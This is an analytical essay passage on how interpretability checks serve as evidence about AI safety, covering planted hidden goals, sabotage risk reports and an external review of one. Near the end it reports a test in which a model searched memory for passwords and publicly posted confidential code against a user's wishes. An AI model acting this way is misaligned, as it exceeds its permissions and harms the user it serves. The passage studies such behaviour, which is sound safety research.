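*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes designing models so that a program can check specific claims about a circuit, such as whether it makes the same decisions as a written rule within a stated domain. It explicitly does not aim to verify a whole language model. Cheng argues that researchers should use interpretability to reduce the most dangerous blind spots and should not expect a complete explanation. Cheng would rely on restricting what a model can do, for example through its permissions, because such limits don't depend on knowing what happens inside it. This advice is sensible even if the argument about expert systems fails.

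The dispute depends partly on whether the noise in large networks has a discoverable structure. If it doesn't, Gross and colleagues' problem will get worse as networks get deeper. I think the ambitious view also underestimates how hard it is to specify safety, which, unlike accuracy on permutations, lacks a definition that a program can check.

A check can provide useful evidence about safety without proving that a model is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often the check would catch a real problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal, and an interpretability check would flag 60 percent of models with such a goal and 5 percent of those without. If the check finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5 percent. If the goal mostly uses unexplained components and the check would catch it only 20 percent of the time,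 the chance falls only to 8.6 percent. The developer can't determine from a graph's replacement score which of these catch rates is right. Researchers can estimate the rate by planting hidden goals in test models, although real ones might be harder to find.

Companies' own safety assessments treat interpretability as one kind of evidence among several. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic first argues that its training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own. It then cites an alignment assessment that draws on simulated scenarios and interpretability, among other things. It also argues that the model could not have undermined this assessment, citing "exploratory" interpretability investigations and evidence about the model's limited reliability, its ability to recognise tests, and its skill at sabotage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February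 2026) organises its case about sabotage in much the same way. Neither argument depends on having explained most of the model.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined one such argument as a whole. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's case that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and METR had access to an unredacted draft. Such ratings can change within months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August.

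Interpretability has helped more specifically in studying bad behaviour that developers had already found. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model searching a computer's memory for passwords and posting confidential code publicly against a user's wishes. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these episodes. The posted code is evidence of harm by itself, and the features are a clue to what the model was computing when it acted. They are weaker evidence of intent, because a feature labelled "concealment" might also activate when a model merely recognises that its action looks secretive.
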